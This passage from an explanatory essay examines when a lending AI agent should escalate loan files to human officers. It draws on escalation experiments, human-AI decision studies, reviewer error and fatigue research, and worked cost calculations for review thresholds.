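The expert program in those experiments was able to solve nearly every task it could still reach. A more realistic test used 300 new tasks and two controllers that could hand a task over to GPT-5.4, which then finished it itself. One controller handed over when failure looked likely, and the other had learned from the results of earlier handovers.

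| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | 0% | 24% | 76% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | −0.391 |
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% | 36% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on the value of handing over | 35% | 45% | 27% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on the value of handing over a task did so less often and succeeded more often. It also succeeded more often than a policy of handing over every task, so more escalation didn't mean better results. In the rows where successes and failures add up to less than 100%, the controller quit the remaining tasks.

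The last row is a reason for caution, because quitting at once scored −0.010 and only one policy did better, by 0.030 points, with no margin of error reported. Much of the skill in this test may have been knowing when to give up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from better stopping and how much from better handovers.

The method reduced regret by 0.396 in ALFWorld with the expert program, but by only 0.076 in a set of simulated science tasks and 0.029 on school mathematics. On a set of factual questions, the reduction of 0.019 could have been due to chance. For the mathematics and factual questions, "handing over" meant asking the same model to check its answer, which often didn't change the result.

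Lenders also have cases where human review doesn't help. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent is 75% confident in its decision on each of two loan files. In one, the payslip is a blurred scan, and an officer who asks for a clean copy will be right 99% of the time. In the other, the payslip is a good forgery that would fool the officer as easily as the agent. A $50 review would prevent $240 in expected mistakes on the first file and none on the second, even though the agent is equally confident in both.

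The lender can't learn this distinction from its existing records, because the officer's decision is always counted as correct in them. To measure what a review achieves, the lender needs an answer that doesn't come from the reviewer, such as a second officer's independent decision, a confirmed forgery or, eventually, repayment.

### Do people decide better with an agent's advice?

An officer who reviews a file usually sees the agent's recommendation, so the relevant measure is how well the two perform together. One experiment found no sign that people responded to calibration, so better calibrating the agent's confidence may not improve officers' decisions.

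Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, recruited 175 people online to play loan officers. For each of 20 loan applications, participants rated how likely they were to approve it, saw a model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Groups of 35 saw different versions of the estimate. Participants' ratings followed the calibrated estimates no more closely than the uncalibrated ones, and participants reported about the same trust in both.

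This is weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter. The original model's calibration error was only 0.064, and reducing it to 0.006 would have moved most of the figures by a few points. Few people would notice a change that small over 20 applications. A correction from 95% to 84%, like the lender's, might have a larger effect.

Nizri and colleagues had more success when they also corrected for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The perceived probability is

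w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore reversed the formula and showed people exaggerated figures. Ratings then followed the model significantly more closely than with the calibrated figures alone. On loans, however, the same correction worked about as well on the uncalibrated model.

By this formula, the lender would have to show an officer about 94% for the officer to treat the agent's confidence as 84%, and 94% is almost exactly the overconfident figure the agent originally stated. An officer who took the figure literally, or software that compared it with a threshold, would again be relying on an overconfident number. The experiment also measured whether people followed the model, not whether they made better decisions. Following the model more closely improves decisions only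 when the model is the better judge.

#### Showing loan specialists less

In a larger experiment, the model's judgments were better than those of professionals. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, decide on simplified applications from Home Credit. The specialists saw each applicant's income, age, time in work, loan details and credit scores. They earned ten cents for every correct decision, which meant approving a loan the borrower repaid on time or refusing one the borrower didn't.

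Each specialist decided ten applications in each of five conditions. They had no AI advice in one condition and saw the model's score, from 0 to 100, in another. In the other three, they saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 66% |
| Specialists alone | 68% |
| Specialists with the full score | 70% |
| Specialists told whether the score is above 50 | 74% |
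| The AI model alone | 82% |

The specialists did better with less information, apparently because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. A specialist with doubts about an applicant might ignore a score of 55, but "above 50" covers both 55 and 95, so it looks like stronger support and the specialist is more likely to follow it. The cut-off has to be in the right place. At 30 and 70, the specialists did no better than with the full score.

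The short message also saved time. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the cut-off at 50, about 7% less than with the full score.

A cut-off of 50 was right because both kinds of mistake were equally bad for the specialists. A lender that would lose $1,500 on a default and earn $150 on repayment should set its cut-off at $1,500 / ($1,500 + $150), or 91%, and approve only when the chance of repayment is higher.

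The message improved men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6 compared with no advice, although the two groups were about equally accurate alone. Less experienced specialists also gained more. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered a choice of assistance, 69 people chose the full score, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI.

Even the best condition scored eight points below the model alone, so specialist review made the result worse on average in every condition. But Dreyfuss and Hoong designed the task so that the specialists knew nothing the model didn't, whereas a real loan officer can telephone an employer or notice that a bank statement looks odd. The decisions were also hypothetical and brief, and a ten-cent bonus is a much weaker incentive than responsibility for a bad loan.

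The pattern also appears outside lending. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use algorithms, describes a laboratory study in which people predicted better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still significantly worse than the algorithm. In another study, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. The review also reports that some judges did better than the algorithm.

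#### What human review added at LendingClub

Human reviewers do seem to have added something at LendingClub, the online lender whose records appear in several of the earlier studies. Most lenders send their doubtful cases to people, so simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed borrowers would mix up the effect of the review with the reason for it. LendingClub, however, chose some borrowers at random for verification by staff after its algorithm had assessed them. Woo, Kim and Ryu's *Second Opinions* used data from 2007 to 2020 to match verified borrowers with unverified ones who had identical recorded credit profiles.

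Borrowers who went through verification paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond the algorithm's own assessment. Higher rates can cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, but Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate out this effect, and concluded that reviewers were mainly recognising risk that the algorithm had missed.

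The study's explanation is that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently. It seems at least as likely that verification turned up new facts, since checking documents is its purpose. The study also suggests that some of the increase was caution, because a reviewer gets more blame for a loan that goes bad than for a rate that is slightly too high. If so, some reliable borrowers paid more because a person reviewed their file. The study is about interest rates, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would be any better at deciding which loans to approve.

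The two lending studies are consistent if a reviewer's value comes mostly from finding new information. In one, specialists who saw only the model's inputs made its decisions worse. In the other, staff who could ask for documents improved on an algorithm's decisions. A lender that wants its reviews to be worth $50 should probably spend the money on phone calls and documents rather than on rereading the same file.

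Who does the review also matters. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of discrimination in AI-assisted decisions, considers a lender that sends its model's uncertain cases to a person. If that person refuses applicants the model would have accepted, and does so more often for some groups than for others, those groups can end up worse off than under the model alone. A few reviewers can recognise good applicants whom the model underrates because its training data included too few people like them, but nobody knows how to identify those reviewers in advance.

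### The lender with fallible reviewers

Suppose the lender's officers are wrong on 5% of the files they review. A review then costs $50 for the officer's time and, on average, another 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 for the officer's mistakes. The agent should act alone when its own mistakes cost less than that:

(1 − p) × $1,000 < $50 + $50

p > 90%

The threshold falls from 95% to 90%. All the lender's costs change too:

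| Policy | Officers never wrong | Officers wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Officers review all 1,000 files | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent keeps the 600 files it rates at 95% | $116,000 | $136,000 |
| Agent keeps the 300 files picked out by the better signal | $41,000 | $76,000 |

The agent's original rule still loses money, because its accuracy on those 600 files is 84%, below the 90% threshold. But using the better signal now saves $24,000 compared with full review, up from $9,000. The saving grew only because the lender's officers are worse than the lender thought.

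#### Who checks the answer key?

The table treats the agent's 98% on the best 300 files as its true accuracy, but the lender measured how often the agent agreed with the officers' decisions. If the officers are wrong on 5% of those files, the agent must share at least three fifths of their mistakes, because it disagrees with them on only 2% of the files. Its true accuracy is then between 93% and 97%, depending on who is right when the two disagree.

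Even 93% is above the new threshold, so the lender should still let the agent keep those files. The total cost would be between $79,000 and $91,000 instead of $76,000. If the true figure was 93%, the lender would have been wrong to let the agent keep the files under the old threshold of 95%, so it has to correct both numbers together.

#### Harder files and missed mistakes

The officers' error rate may rise above 5% once the agent takes the easy files. Suppose officers are wrong on 1% of the 300 files the agent would keep. To average 5% over all 1,000, they must be wrong on 6.7% of the other 700. The total cost with the better signal is then $88,000, which cuts the $24,000 saving in half. The lender gains less from giving the agent easy files because officers already make few mistakes on them.

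Reviewers can also fail in another way, by missing the agent's mistakes. If they catch a share d of the mistakes and never overturn a correct decision, a review is worth its cost only when

(1 − p) × d × $1,000 > $50

The threshold is also 90% if an officer catches half of the mistakes. On the 600 files where the agent is wrong 16% of the time, a review is worth its $50 cost only if officers catch at least 31% of the agent's mistakes. If they catch fewer, perhaps because they approve whatever the agent recommends, letting the agent decide alone would be cheaper.

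That is as much a reason to improve the reviews as to give the agent more authority. If the lender halved the officers' error rate from 5% to 2.5%, it would save $17,500 on the 700 files they still review, nearly twice the $9,000 that the better signal saves when reviewers are perfect. A lender that responds to poor reviews only by lowering the threshold will spend less on reviews but make more mistakes.

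The 5% is low if the lender cares about repayment. The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment were wrong on at least 26% of applications in every condition. Putting 26% into the formula gives a threshold of 69%, but the lender couldn't use it, because both error rates have to be measured against the same kind of right answer and the lender doesn't know how well its agent predicts repayment.

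### Tired reviewers and waiting applicants

A narrow authority can also wear out the people who take on the extra work. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed a month of requests from a bank's business customers to change their loan terms. The bank's software decided 64,950 of the 95,041 requests (68%) and left the less straightforward ones to people. The bank's 30 full-time credit officers decided 26,501 of those, an average of 46 each per day.

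Officers approved fewer requests between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., and again after 5 p.m., than they did early in the morning. For a typical request, the chance of approval was about 36% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower in the two hours after noon. Baer and Schnall interpret this as fatigue, which makes people fall back on the easier decision, here refusal. They estimate that if every request had been decided as it would have been early in the day, officers would have approved 569 more, and the bank would have collected another $509,023 that month.

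The estimate comes from only about 32 additional repaid loans, so it depends heavily on a few large ones. The time of day also mattered much less than which officer reviewed the application. Some officers differed from a colleague of the same seniority by more than ten times the midday effect. A lender worried about inconsistent reviews should probably compare its officers before changing their break times.

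It is also uncertain whether fatigue was the cause. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect among nurses on a Swedish telephone advice service. The team published its hypotheses and methods before the main analysis, which most earlier researchers hadn't done, and compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day, because different kinds of patient may call at different hours. Nurses late in their shift were no more likely to fall back on their usual answer or to rate cases as more urgent, and the data favoured "no effect" by more than 22 to 1 in every main test.

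Andersson and colleagues don't rule out fatigue in other jobs, and deciding on loans all day may differ from answering calls. But Baer and Schnall relied on the time of day, the kind of measure the Swedish study avoided as unreliable. The lender has better reasons to limit its officers' workload, such as the time each review takes.

A narrower authority affects applicants mostly by making them wait longer. At 46 files a day, one officer would need about 22 working days to review all 1,000 of the lender's files and about 15 to review 700. The daily figure comes from decisions about existing loans, and new applications could take more or less time. None of these studies measured how long applicants waited or what they lost by waiting.

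The little evidence available suggests that some applicants never finish a review. Harvard D3, a Harvard University site, cites a 2010 case study of LendingClub in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed manual verification didn't get through it, partly because they failed to respond to the company's requests. Some may have been dishonest, in which case the review worked as intended. Others may have found the money elsewhere or lacked the time to send more documents. The lender's $50 includes none of the honest applicants' losses, so its calculation will tend to send too many of them to an officer.
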